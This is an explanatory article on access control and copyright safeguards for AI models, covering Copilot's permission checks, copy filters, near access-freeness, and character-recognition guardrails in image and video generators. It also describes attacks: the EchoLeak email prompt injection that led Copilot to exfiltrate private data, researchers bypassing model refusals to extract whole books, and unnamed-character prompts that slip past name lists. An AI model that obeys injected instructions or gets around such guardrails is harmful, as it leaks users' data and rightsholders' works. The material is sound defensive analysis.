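A citation can reveal a document's main point through its title alone, as with a file called "Dock strike: grounds for terminating the Northport contract". In Copilot the damage is limited because the user could open the file anyway, but an assistant that cited files a user couldn't open would leak information. If a user asks for a document they aren't allowed to see, the safest reply is the one the assistant would give if the document didn't exist.

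Microsoft's documentation lists other gaps. Copilot Chat doesn't recognise labels or encryption on data it draws from outside sources through plugins and connectors. The policies don't cover calendar invitations, and they can't scan files users upload into a prompt. A label on a SharePoint site doesn't carry over to the items inside it.

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential from users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite policies that should have excluded them. The fault came to light on 21 January, according to Willing (2026) in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributes it to a code error, and TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Microsoft has deployed a fix.

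According to the small blog Intelligibberish, Microsoft said in its defence that nobody saw data they weren't already authorised to see. That is plausible, since the emails were in the users' own folders. But the customers had limited both who could read the emails and whether an assistant could process them, and only the limit on readers worked. A deployer therefore has to test the two limits separately.

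### When the program has more rights than the user

Copilot searches with the permissions of the person using it. Many simpler assistants instead log in to the document store with their own account, which can read everything because it serves every user. If the marketing employee asks such an assistant for the penalty clause, the store receives a request from a trusted program and returns the contract. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Arceo and Narsing list it among the main weaknesses of agents, systems in which a model chooses which tools to call, such as a search engine, a database or an email program.

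The remedy is to send the user's identity with every call and to require that both the program and the user have permission. Azure AI Search requires both. Giving the program fewer permissions also helps. Microsoft's engineers warn against a common SharePoint setting that gives an application access to every site in the organisation, and they used one that gives access only to the sites an administrator adds.

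These checks have to run on a server that the deployer controls. If the user's app decides which tools to call, someone can modify the app to skip the filtered search and call an unfiltered one. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, moving this work to the server added about three seconds to each answer and roughly halved the number of requests the system could handle at busy times.

Passing on the user's identity doesn't help when the attacker is someone other than the user. The model receives the user's instructions and the retrieved documents as one stream of text, and it may follow a sentence in a document as if the user had written it. An outsider who gets a document into the store, or just sends an email, can then act with the permissions of any user whose assistant retrieves it.

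EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that an attacker could exploit by sending an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved the email, the instructions could make it gather private data and place the data inside a link to the attacker's server. Security researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished its patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft says that no attacker obtained customers' data this way, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

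Checking the user's permissions would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the victim was entitled to everything Copilot read. Arceo and Narsing's 90 hostile prompts don't cover this case, because in those prompts the attacker was the person typing.

Willison (2025), a software developer, attributes such attacks to a combination of private data, text from untrusted people and a way to send information out. A deployer can prevent the theft by removing any one of them. The legal department's assistant needs the private data, and it needs the untrusted text because the other side's lawyers wrote many of the contracts, so the deployer has to remove the ways to send information out. While a contract is in the prompt, the assistant should not be able to open web pages, load images from outside addresses or send email without a person's approval.

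Tool use can also leak information without any attack. When a model searches the web, it sends another company search terms that it chose after reading the user's files. Microsoft's documentation for an earlier version of Copilot gives the example of a user asking for a report on Fabrikam, an invented firm that the user's company may buy. Copilot sends only "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", so the searches reveal an interest in the firm but not the possible purchase. Microsoft now offers, in preview, a policy that stops web searches when a prompt contains certain kinds of sensitive information.

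### Caches, memory and logs

Services often save answers to avoid computing them twice. Suppose a lawyer asks the invented assistant for the late-delivery penalty, and the service stores the answer under the wording of her question. If the marketing employee later asks the same question, the service could return the stored answer without checking permissions. To prevent this, the deployer can store each answer with the permissions it depended on and reuse it only for people who hold all of them. Arceo and Narsing warn that results from an agent's tools can leak through caches in the same way.

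Conversation memory is harder to control, because an assistant may learn something from one group of people and repeat it to another. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) attaches to each remembered item a list of the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. The assistant may use the item only if everyone now present is on that list. If a lawyer mentions the penalty in a private chat, the assistant can't use it in a group chat that includes marketing. A summary that combines several items may go only to people who are on every item's list. When the system can't identify someone in the conversation, it uses public items only.

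Liu tested the audience rule on 10,000 synthetic conversation histories. An ordinary memory search put at least one forbidden item into 82% of the prompts it assembled. With the rule, no forbidden item entered any of 200,000 prompts. The rule also improved recall by 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, because forbidden items no longer took up any of the five places in the system's selection. The guarantee depends on the messaging service identifying every participant correctly.

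Microsoft's agent for Teams channels applies a weaker rule. According to Microsoft, it checks only the access rights of the person who asks, so it can summarise a document that some other members of the channel can't open. The person asking gets a warning, and administrators can turn the agent off.

Logging full prompts for debugging can expose the same text to other people. The log will contain every contract passage that the assistant retrieved, and the engineers who read it are probably not in the legal department. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing company AI systems, lists the minimum to record for each retrieval: the query, the user or agent, the documents' IDs and versions, and the reason for allowing or refusing access. An auditor can use this record to check the decisions without reading the contracts, although the queries may need protection.

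### Articles fetched under a licence

The same check can enforce a publisher's terms. AGL-1 lists the user's role, contractual permissions, time-limited rights and business purpose among the conditions that retrieval should obey. A grounding licence lets a service feed a publisher's articles to a model as it answers. Under such a licence, the assistant could fetch articles from the publisher's servers instead of training a module on them. The subscriber and date conditions that controlled the module would then apply to the search. A display licence, like Getty's with OpenAI, instead covers showing existing works.

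The publisher can also enforce the end date by refusing requests from 2028 onwards. This protects the publisher even if the deployer's code is wrong, whereas a deployer who forgets to delete a trained module goes on using it. But the deployer may have saved copies of articles to make answers faster. Liu and colleagues cite research in which vectors that a database had marked as deleted stayed in the index until the operator rebuilt it, and an attacker could turn them back into text. The licence should therefore limit how long the deployer may keep fetched articles and require it to rebuild the index when the licence ends. A publisher worried about this could run the search itself and return only the passages needed for each answer.

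The 50-word quotation limit still needs its own control, and few researchers have studied users who are allowed to retrieve a text but not copy it. Of the 118 studies in the survey, only 16 considered an attacker who was an authorised user. In Liu and colleagues' own experiment, under ordinary retrieval, unprotected models in 64% to 89% of cases copied runs of 20 tokens from documents they were forbidden to quote. A filter that removed matching runs of eight words reduced this to zero, even against an attacker who could ask three questions and adapt each one to the previous answer. But the attacker still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from the model Qwen3 8B.

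This result is mostly good for the publisher, whose licence allows summaries. The company's contracts still need the check before retrieval, because a copy filter would not stop the model from revealing the penalty rate.

The deployer can also limit quotation by sending the model less text. If the service sends a summary and one 50-word excerpt instead of the full article, the model has only that excerpt to quote from, apart from anything it memorised in training. The service would have to send the same excerpt each time, because otherwise a user could collect a new one with every question. Sending less text can make answers worse. In one study in the survey, a method that withheld some retrieved passages reduced copying but also cut the overlap between the system's answers and the correct ones from 0.39 to 0.13.

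### The legal department's contracts

For the invented assistant, the server would run these steps before each search:

```
user    = identity from the login
viewers = everyone in this conversation
groups  = each viewer's groups, from the staff directory
if every viewer is in the legal department:
    search the contracts index with the user's credentials
    turn off web access and outgoing email for this answer
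```

When the marketing employee asks for the penalty clause, the server doesn't search the contracts index. The assistant answers the rest of her message and says it found nothing about the clause. If a lawyer joins her in a group chat and asks the same question, the assistant still doesn't search the contracts, because one of the viewers is outside the department. The lawyer can ask in a private chat. Outside lawyers need accounts in the legal group, preferably with an end date.

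The marketing employee might still work out the penalty from documents she is allowed to read. An invoice for €1 million with a deduction of €40,000 for late delivery suggests a rate of 4%, and an assistant is good at finding such connections. The permission check can't prevent this, so the company has to decide whether invoices for the same shipments belong in the restricted group too.

The other case that the company's licence left open is staff who change jobs. The table shows when a lawyer who moves to marketing at noon on a Monday would lose access to each copy of a contract.

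| Where the text is | When she loses access |
|---|---|
| Contracts index, with access granted to the legal group | At her next request, or when any cached group list expires |
| Contracts index, with access granted to her by name | After the next ingestion run, up to a day later if it runs nightly |
| Shared cache of answers | At her next request, if the service stores permissions with each answer |
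| The assistant's memory | Never, for items recorded while she was present, unless someone removes her from their lists |
| Her saved conversations | Never, unless the service checks them again |
| Files she downloaded | Never |

The deployer can apply current permissions to saved conversations by storing the IDs of the source documents with each answer. When a user reopens a conversation, the server checks whether they can still read those documents and hides any answer that relied on one they can't. The same check would work for the archive if the publisher and the deployer agree that saved quotations should disappear in January 2028.

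## Stopping copied text as it is generated

The permission check determines which articles the model reads, but it doesn't limit how much of the publisher's text the model copies into its answer. To limit copying, the service has to compare the model's output with the protected text, either during or after generation.

### Changing the next word

The simplest filter uses an index of protected sequences. The deployer converts every run of, say, ten tokens in the archive, including overlapping runs, into a short numerical code. An archive of 210 million tokens has about 210 million such runs, so at 64 bits each the codes would take up about 1.7 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary server's memory. A run that isn't in the archive would share a code with a protected one about once in 90 billion lookups.

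The filter checks the index each time the model is about to add a token:

```
candidate = token drawn from the model's probabilities
run       = last nine tokens of the answer + candidate
if run is in the index:
    set the candidate's probability to zero, rescale the rest, draw again
```

Suppose the archive contains the sentence "The dockers walked out at dawn on Monday and nine weeks later they walked back in", the model has memorised it, and each word is one token. After "Monday and", the model gives "nine" a probability of 97% and "ten" a probability of 1%. The word "nine" would complete a ten-token match, so the filter removes it, and rescaling raises "ten" to 33%. There is now a good chance that the assistant will falsely report a ten-week strike, in a sentence almost identical to the original.

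After the changed word, the model can copy nine more tokens before the filter acts again. If it keeps reciting, about 90% of a memorised article gets through. Indexing shorter runs would catch more, but it would also block phrases that any reporter might write, such as "told a press conference on Monday afternoon". Instead of swapping a word, it is usually better for the service to end the quotation, or to discard the sentence and have the model write it again from the facts.

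### Matching finished suggestions in code assistants

Code assistants check for copying after the model has written its suggestion. GitHub's *Preview*, a 2022 announcement about its Copilot assistant, describes a setting that blocks suggestions of 150 or more characters matching public code, ignoring whitespace. GitHub's current documentation gives roughly the same threshold. Copilot compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub.

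The user or their organisation chooses whether Copilot discards a matching suggestion or shows it with a reference to the matching files and to the code's licence, if GitHub found one. Some Copilot products can't block matches, and GitHub gives references there instead. A reference is often more useful than a block, because many open-source licences permit copying if the copier credits the author. GitHub says matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions.

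GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so it can miss recent code, and it excludes private repositories and code hosted outside GitHub. Copilot looks up references for an inline suggestion only when the programmer accepts it, and doesn't check suggestions that the programmer has altered.

For English prose, 150 characters is about 25 words, or half the publisher's limit. A newspaper filter would need a much more up-to-date index than Copilot's, because readers are most likely to ask about this week's articles. Like Copilot's filter, it should also check the surrounding text. Otherwise a user could type the first 45 words of a paragraph and ask for the next ten, and a filter that checked only the answer would miss the copying.

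### What an exact match misses, and what it wrongly blocks

None of these versions of the dockers sentence would match a ten-token index:

| Version | Text | Would removing spaces and capitals help? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Port workers struck at daybreak on Monday and stayed out for nine weeks" | No |
| Translation | "Les dockers ont débrayé lundi à l'aube" | No |
| Altered spacing | "T h e d o c k e r s w a l k e d o u t" | Yes |

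The paraphrase is mostly harmless under the publisher's licence, which allows summaries. The translation is a bigger problem, because a translated article can replace the original for a reader abroad. The earlier question of whether a translated sentence counts as a quotation is settled by default, because an exact filter lets every translated sentence through. To catch translations, the service would need a model that compares meanings, but it would also flag independent reports of the same strike.

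The filter also blocks text that users are entitled to receive. A newspaper archive contains many of other people's words, including ministers' speeches, court judgments and company press releases. A student who asks for a passage from a judgment could be refused because the paper once printed it. A freelance writer who pastes in her own published article for proofreading would get it back with occasional words changed.

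The deployer can fix the second case by exempting any run that also appears in text the user supplied. For the first, the publisher could mark the passages it doesn't own. Removing every passage that also appears elsewhere on the web would be risky, because models memorise widely copied articles most readily.

### Near access-freeness

A different approach looks at probabilities instead of lists of text. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, start from American copyright law, under which an owner has to show that the copier had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar. They compare the deployed model with a "safe" model that never trained on the work. For a prompt x, the deployed model p is k-near access-free if, for every protected work and every possible answer y,

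```
log₂ [ p(y | x) ÷ safe(y | x) ] ≤ k
```

The loss k is measured in bits, so the probability of copying the work is at most 2ᵏ times the probability that the safe model would produce the same text by chance. For a long passage, that second probability is normally tiny.

Training a separate safe model for every work would be impossible, so Vyas and colleagues train just two. They divide the training data into halves that share no protected work, and train model q₁ on one half and q₂ on the other. For any given work, at least one of the two has never seen it. They then combine the models by taking the smaller probability for each answer and dividing by a total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

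```
p(y | x) = min( q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x) ) ÷ Z(x)
```

Z depends on how much the two models disagree. The usual measure of disagreement is the total variation distance, TV, which is half the sum of |q₁ − q₂| over all answers. The smaller of two numbers equals their average minus half their difference, so adding up the minimums gives Z = 1 − TV. Since p can't exceed either model's probability divided by Z,

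```
probability of copying ≤ safe model's probability of copying ÷ (1 − TV)
```

Suppose that q₁ has memorised a passage and produces it with probability 0.3, while q₂ was not trained on it and would produce it with probability 10⁻¹². If the total variation distance between them is 0.5, the combined model produces the passage with probability at most 10⁻¹² ÷ 0.5, or 2 × 10⁻¹². Averaging the two models instead would give 0.15.

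This calculation treats the whole answer as one choice. A language model can't list every possible answer to work out Z, so the simplest alternative is to apply the rule to each token, but then the losses add up. If the distance between the two models is 0.5 at every token, the loss is −log₂(1 − 0.5) = 1 bit per token, or 50 bits for a 50-token passage. That multiplies the bound by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. A bound of 10⁻¹² becomes about 1,100, which guarantees nothing because no probability is above 1. The combined model might still copy very rarely. To keep the loss to 10 bits, and the bound to about 10⁻⁹, the distance could be only about 0.13 at each token.

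Another method from Vyas and colleagues checks complete answers from an ordinary model trained on everything. The system draws an answer and accepts it only if its probability under that model is at most 2ᵏ times its probability under each of q₁ and q₂. Otherwise it draws again. If half the answers pass, the bound loosens by one bit, to k + 1 bits, so k = 10 would give about 2 × 10⁻⁹ in the example above. Long answers are more likely to fail because small differences between the models accumulate, and each rejection requires more computation.

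### Objections, and Cohen's answer

Near access-freeness requires all copies of a work to be in the same half of the training data. If the publisher's strike report also ran in 40 regional papers, both models would probably train on it and assign it a high probability. Vyas and colleagues allow for a limited number of copies by splitting the data further, but with 41 copies, the method would need 42 models to guarantee that at least one had not trained on the report. Several legal scholars consider deduplication on the necessary scale infeasible.

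Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, writing on generative AI and copyright, object that the definition gets the law wrong, because it is no defence to say that you would have copied the work from somewhere else. The objection matters most when the safe model is itself likely to produce the text. If a model copies a passage once in 500 billion answers, the legal theory hardly matters. Vyas and colleagues leave open whether courts will accept their standard.

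The technical objections are harder to answer. Aloni Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a model can satisfy the definition and still reproduce its training data word for word. One proof uses a prompt that describes a work's ideas without quoting it. Suppose q₁ responds to that prompt by reproducing the work with probability 1, while q₂ reproduces it with probability 10⁻¹² and otherwise writes something else. The work is the only answer both models can give. Dividing by Z, which is also 10⁻¹², raises the work's probability to 1. This doesn't violate the bound, because the distance between the models is so close to 1 that the bound allows anything.

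The other proof concerns repeated questions. The definition limits the leak from each prompt to k bits but doesn't limit the total, so a user who asks enough questions could recover an entire dataset, however small k is. Both proofs use training methods that Cohen designed for them, so they show what the definition permits, and he thinks the approach may still be useful in practice. In an attack closer to real use, Li, Shen and Kawaguchi's automated user reliably got infringing outputs from a protected model, although their version of the protection differed from the original.

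Cohen instead considers what the user would do in a hypothetical "clean room", with a model trained without the work or anything derived from it. A user who would almost never copy the work there is blameless, and the developer should guarantee that she will almost never copy it with the real model either. The guarantee covers any number of prompts, including prompts that describe the work's ideas.

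Cohen proves that differential privacy, the noisy training method that Shi and colleagues recommend for private data, provides this guarantee if no more than one item in the training data derives from any protected work. The risk is then at most roughly

```
risk with the real model ≈ e^ε × N × (risk in the clean room)
```

where ε measures how much a single item can affect training, with smaller values meaning more noise, and N is the number of protected works in the data. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, the multiplier is about 30 million. Someone who accepted a 10% risk of copying would need a clean-room risk of about 3 in a billion, which is near the limit of what Cohen thinks a careful person can achieve. A novelist who wanted a risk of one in a billion would need about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. (Cohen's own illustrations are less demanding than his formula.) He calls the result mostly theoretical. It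 also offers nothing to the publisher against a user who deliberately asks for the archive, because that user isn't blameless.

### How much of a book commercial models have reproduced

A study from January 2026, *Extracting books from production language models*, tested what the safeguards on four commercial models stopped in practice. The researchers tried to recover thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States, including *1984*, *The Hobbit* and *A Game of Thrones*. They counted only passages of at least 100 nearly identical words, in the right order. These are their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

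| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to bypass their safeguards, but Gemini and Grok complied without this. GPT-4.1 later refused to continue after the first chapter. Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, the last two of which are out of copyright. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. No model reproduced any of the romance novel *The Duchess War*, or of a control novel published after the models' training ended. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies' safeguards.

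The same counting method would also make a better filter than a ten-token index. It joins matching runs separated by a word or two, so an article with every tenth word changed would register as about 90% copied. It takes more computation than a table lookup, but a service could run it only on finished answers.

The researchers ran the tests in August and September 2025, and their method still worked on some of the systems on 9 December. The study doesn't cover the models that the four companies have released since, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to current services. In the lawsuits over song lyrics, the two sides make contradictory claims about newer models.

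### The guardrails in Concord v. Anthropic

In October 2023 Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, over song lyrics. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is under way. The two sides resolved part of that request by agreement in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which Judge Eumi Lee approved on 2 January 2025.

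Under the agreement, Anthropic must keep its existing "guardrails" against infringing output and apply them consistently to the text input and output of new models and products. It may change them if this doesn't materially reduce their effectiveness. If the publishers report that lyrics are appearing in output, Anthropic must investigate and reply in writing, either explaining how and when it will fix the problem or stating that it won't. The court can enforce the agreement. Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing, and the dispute over training continued.

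The agreement doesn't specify a technique, a number of words or an acceptable leakage rate. Since it sets no baseline, the publishers would find it hard to prove that a new version is materially less effective. A licence could avoid this by naming a set of test prompts and a maximum leakage rate. The agreement's complaints procedure is worth copying, because the rightsholder is often the first to notice a leak.

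Judge Lee denied the rest of the injunction request in March 2025. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), that ruling dealt only with training, because the agreement had already settled outputs. In October 2025 the guardrails came up again, this time as evidence against Anthropic. The publishers argued that the guardrails, which analysed prompts and answers, had alerted Anthropic to users receiving lyrics. Loeb & Loeb reports that the judge found this sufficient for a claim of contributory infringement to proceed. A deployer's filter logs may therefore establish what it knew. Logging less would be a poor response, since an operator that acts on every match is much better placed than one that can't say what its model produced.

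Both sides then asked the court to rule without a trial. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers say that Claude gave verbatim or near-verbatim lyrics to all 499 songs in the case when asked directly, and reproduced lyrics in response to dozens of indirect requests. They cite a Supreme Court ruling that copying 300 words from a manuscript of more than 200,000 was not fair use. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), the publishers also say that Anthropic added its guardrails only after they sued.

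According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic replies that it had long used guardrails and later strengthened them, that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs, and that the person who writes the prompt is the direct infringer. The Munich court took the opposite view of the prompter in the GEMA case. PayAuthors also reports that the publishers have dropped their contributory claim. The lawyers argued the motions on 21 October 2026, and the judge had not ruled by 24 October. At another hearing, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, she complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of AI output at issue. These categories also matter for filtering, because a sequence index can catch copied lyrics but is much less likely to catch distorted versions and would miss new songs in a similar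 style.

The same publishers filed a second suit in January 2026 over more than 20,000 songs. Anthropic argued that the complaint contained no example of an infringing answer, while the publishers maintained that Claude still reproduces their lyrics, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026). The judge has since dismissed claims in that suit but allowed the publishers to amend them, Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports. In a third suit, brought by the music company BMG, Anthropic has asked the court to dismiss the output claim as it applies to newer Claude models, and the hearing is in February 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026). The lack of an example in a complaint is weak evidence that the guardrails work,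 because it may only mean that nobody searched thoroughly enough.

### One filter, several limits

A copy filter with a single threshold can't enforce the invented assistant's licences, because the same 40 words from the archive may be shown to a subscriber but not to a colleague without a subscription. Each index entry needs the article's ID so that the filter can look up the licence and combine it with the user's status from the login. The limits below are examples, except the publisher's 50-word limit.

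| Matching text | Who is asking | Longest run allowed | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's archive | Subscriber, until the end of 2027 | 50 words | End the quotation and name the article |
| Publisher's archive | Anyone else | 7 words | Rewrite the sentence |
| Company's contracts | Legal department | No limit | Nothing |
| Company's contracts | Anyone else | 7 words | Withhold the answer and alert the deployer |
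| Other protected text the base model may have memorised | Anyone | 25 words | Rewrite the sentence |

In practice, "none" has to mean about seven words, because almost any sentence shares a few consecutive words with an archive of 300,000 articles. The last line of the contracts rule helps detect failures in earlier controls. The assistant should never have retrieved a contract for someone in marketing, so a match means that an earlier control has failed or that the clause is standard wording used by many companies. The deployer can keep standard wording out of the index.

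The filter has to act before the user sees the text. Most assistants display an answer as the model writes it, so by the time the filter detects a match at the eighth word, a non-subscriber would already have read the other seven. If the service delays the display by eight words, it can remove the whole run and rewrite the sentence. For subscribers, it can show the quotation immediately, keep counting, and close the quotation marks at the fiftieth word.

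If the publisher sets a limit of 50 words per article, the filter also needs a record of what each account has already received. Even then, ten subscribers could together collect 500 words by asking for different parts of the same article, unless the service limits all of them to the same excerpt.

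## Detecting protected characters, voices and likenesses

A copy filter can compare text with the strings in the publisher's archive, but a new drawing of the studio's character matches nothing on any list. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) gives the example that a drawing of a character infringes equally whether the character is dancing or standing still. The service therefore has to recognise the character however the model draws it.

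### Characters that nobody named

A model can also generate a character the user never named. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 50 well-known characters and Playground v2.5, an image generator with public weights. When the prompt named the character, the model drew about 60% of them recognisably. When the prompt described the character in 60 words without naming it, the model still drew about 48%. The words "videogame, plumber" were enough to produce Mario consistently.

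The researchers then looked for the words that trigger each character. The most effective ones came from LAION, a large public collection of captioned web images that developers often use for training. Five words that frequently appear beside a character's name in those captions triggered the character almost as well as a full description, and 20 worked better. This suggests that the model learned the association from the captions. For example, if most of the plumbers in training images captioned with "videogame" were Mario, the model would draw Mario when asked for a videogame plumber.

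In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in March 2026, 11 of them commercial services, with 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. The researchers work for Sony, which owns many characters. On average, recognisable protected content appeared in about 50% of responses to prompts that named the subject and 27–28% of responses to prompts that only described it. The three models that the researchers ran on their own machines refused none of the prompts.

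The services reproduced costumes more reliably than faces. In one set of 56 prompts for Wonder Woman, half of them without her name, they refused 15 and drew her in 40 of the other 41. In the equivalent set for the actor Daniel Craig, they refused 7, but only 19 of the other 49 pictures looked like him. Short dark hair and a strong jawline fit many men, and Hoag and colleagues add that some developers may have removed celebrities from their training data or altered the faces in finished pictures. The main risks for a real person's likeness are therefore a name in the prompt and an uploaded photograph.

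### Controls before the picture exists

The simplest control is a list of names to refuse, which seems to work when the prompt uses the name. The three strictest services in Hoag and colleagues' test, two from Amazon and one from Runway, refused about 80% of the prompts that named their subject, and most of the prompts they let through were for logos. They refused prompts that described the subject without naming it only a fifth to a half as often. A list also blocks innocent requests, such as one that mentions the day Wednesday, which is also the name of an Addams Family character. Misspelling a name was not much help in evading a list in 2024, because the models themselves generally failed to draw the character, but newer models may well draw it despite the typo.

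Another control is to rewrite the request. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 passes each prompt through a language model that is supposed to replace protected characters with something generic. When He et al. imitated this step, the language model rewrote "Mario" as a middle-aged Italian man with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. This removed the name but left a description that still triggers the character.

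Negative prompts work inside the image generator. At each step of removing noise from the picture, the program makes two estimates of what to remove, p for the user's prompt and n for the things to avoid, and combines them:

```
estimate used = n + s × (p − n)
```

The strength s is often around 7.5. At that strength, if p is 0.6 and n is 0.4, the result is 1.9, so each step goes past p, away from the unwanted content. He and colleagues used the character's name and ten associated words as the negative prompt. The table gives their results for Playground v2.5 when the user's prompt was the character's name.

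| Control | Characters recognised, out of 50 | Match with what the user asked for (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 0.75 |
| Negative prompt | 20.7 | 0.72 |
| Rewriting | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Rewriting and negative prompt | 4.3 | 0.81 |

The last column measures whether someone who wanted, say, a cartoon mouse still got one. It matters because a service could reach zero in the other column by returning random noise. The combination was less effective on a video generator, where it cut the count from 28 to 11.

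The 4.3 is probably optimistic for a real service. The researchers assumed that the system already knew which character to put in the negative prompt, which is easy when the user types "Mario" but much harder when the user describes the character instead. A user can even identify a character without describing its appearance, as in the test prompt "A famous mouse character from an old American animation" from *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026).

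### Recognising the finished picture

The service can check the generated picture regardless of what the request said. One method converts the picture into a vector and measures how close it is to the vectors of reference pictures supplied by the rightsholder. This can match a character in a new pose better than a fingerprint can, but a character in one corner of a crowded scene may barely affect the vector, so the service should also compare parts of the picture. Yin and colleagues designed their method to detect such partial matches.

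The other method is to ask a model that can read images. The question can be closed ("Does this picture show Batman?") or open ("Does this picture show any protected character, celebrity or logo?"). He et al. asked the closed question, and their detector was right 82.5% of the time. The closed question needs one query per character, which is fine for a studio that has licensed one character but impractical for checking every character ever published.

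Hoag and colleagues needed a detector that could recognise any protected content, so they compared 14 detectors on 14,809 pictures, 46% of which were labelled as showing it. The best reached 68% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.71, compared with an F1 of 0.63 for answering "yes" every time. These figures imply that it caught about 86% of the protected content and also flagged about 48% of the other pictures. Some of those flags may have been correct, because the labels recorded only whether a particular subject was present, while the detector looked for anything protected. It must also have raised fewer false alarms in the main experiment, where it flagged only about 30% of the pictures generated from descriptions. Even so, the appearance rates in that experiment are rough, and the gap between the rates for named and described prompts is more reliable than either rate.

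Video test sets have a different problem, because clips labelled clean may contain protected characters. The test set in *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) has 500 generated clips. Half were generated from a picture of protected material. The other half were generated from text prompts alone, and the researchers labelled all of these clean because the generator had not seen a reference picture. But in tests by He and colleagues, a video generator drew more than half of the characters from a name alone. A detector that correctly found such a character in a "clean" clip would be marked wrong.

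Startups now sell this kind of recognition as a score. Cheng (2026), in *Can a Copyright Risk Detector for AI-Created Media Protect Artists and Studios?*, reports that CopySight scans pictures and videos for faces, logos and other features and gives each one a "Copy Score". Cheng tested it with a space knight he had made in Google's Gemini, using a prompt tailored to come close to the Mandalorian from *Star Wars*. Such a score is useful to a film-maker worried about accidental copying. But it measures only resemblance, and a licensed picture of a character ought to resemble the character, so the service still has to look up who has permission.

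### Sora 2

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, along with a social app for sharing the results. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, the company restricted uploads of videos and of pictures showing realistic people. But users could generate characters unless the characters' owners objected.

Users took up the offer at once. On 2 October the journalist Matt Belloni posted about making videos with characters owned by Disney, Amazon and Netflix, as Mediaweek reports. One clip put Wednesday Addams, as played by Jenna Ortega, together with Peter Griffin from *Family Guy*. The characters have different owners, so the clip lacked three permissions, one for each character and one for Ortega's likeness. On 6 October the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, issued a statement about the release, according to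 the list in its *Defending Creators*.

After OpenAI promised rightsholders something closer to opt-in, Vermillio claimed in *Disney vs. Sora 2* that Disney's characters kept appearing. Vermillio sells protection services to rightsholders, so it has an interest in saying so. The claim is still plausible, because switching the default changes which characters Sora should block, but Sora still has to recognise them.

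CODA, a Japanese trade body whose members include publishers and animation studios, wrote to OpenAI on 27 October. It had found many Sora videos that closely resembled Japanese works, and it asked OpenAI not to train on its members' content without permission. It also objected to opt-out in principle, because Japanese copyright law generally requires permission in advance, according to the Japanese incident archive 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Remember Who Did What"). The letter came more than three weeks after OpenAI had changed its policy on characters. An opt-in rule for output would not have resolved CODA's complaint about training.

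The permission system for real people was much better because each scope had a verified owner, a list of permitted users and a way to end it. OpusClip's *AI Video News* (2026) describes a feature called Cameos, which let users insert themselves or their friends into videos. To create a cameo, a person made a short recording in the app that confirmed their identity and captured their face and voice. OpenAI said at launch that each person would decide who could use their cameo, and could later withdraw access or remove any video containing it, including other people's drafts. Withdrawing access could not remove copies that someone had already downloaded.

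Characters are harder to handle this way because a studio can't prove on camera that it owns one. Studios can grant permission by contract instead. In December 2025 Disney and OpenAI announced a three-year licence for Sora users to make short videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars*. It excluded performers' likenesses and voices. To enforce those terms, a filter would have to allow a masked or animated character but block the likeness and voice of the actor who plays it, even though both are from the same film. OpenAI states that Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, which left little time to test the arrangement.

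### ByteDance and the film studios

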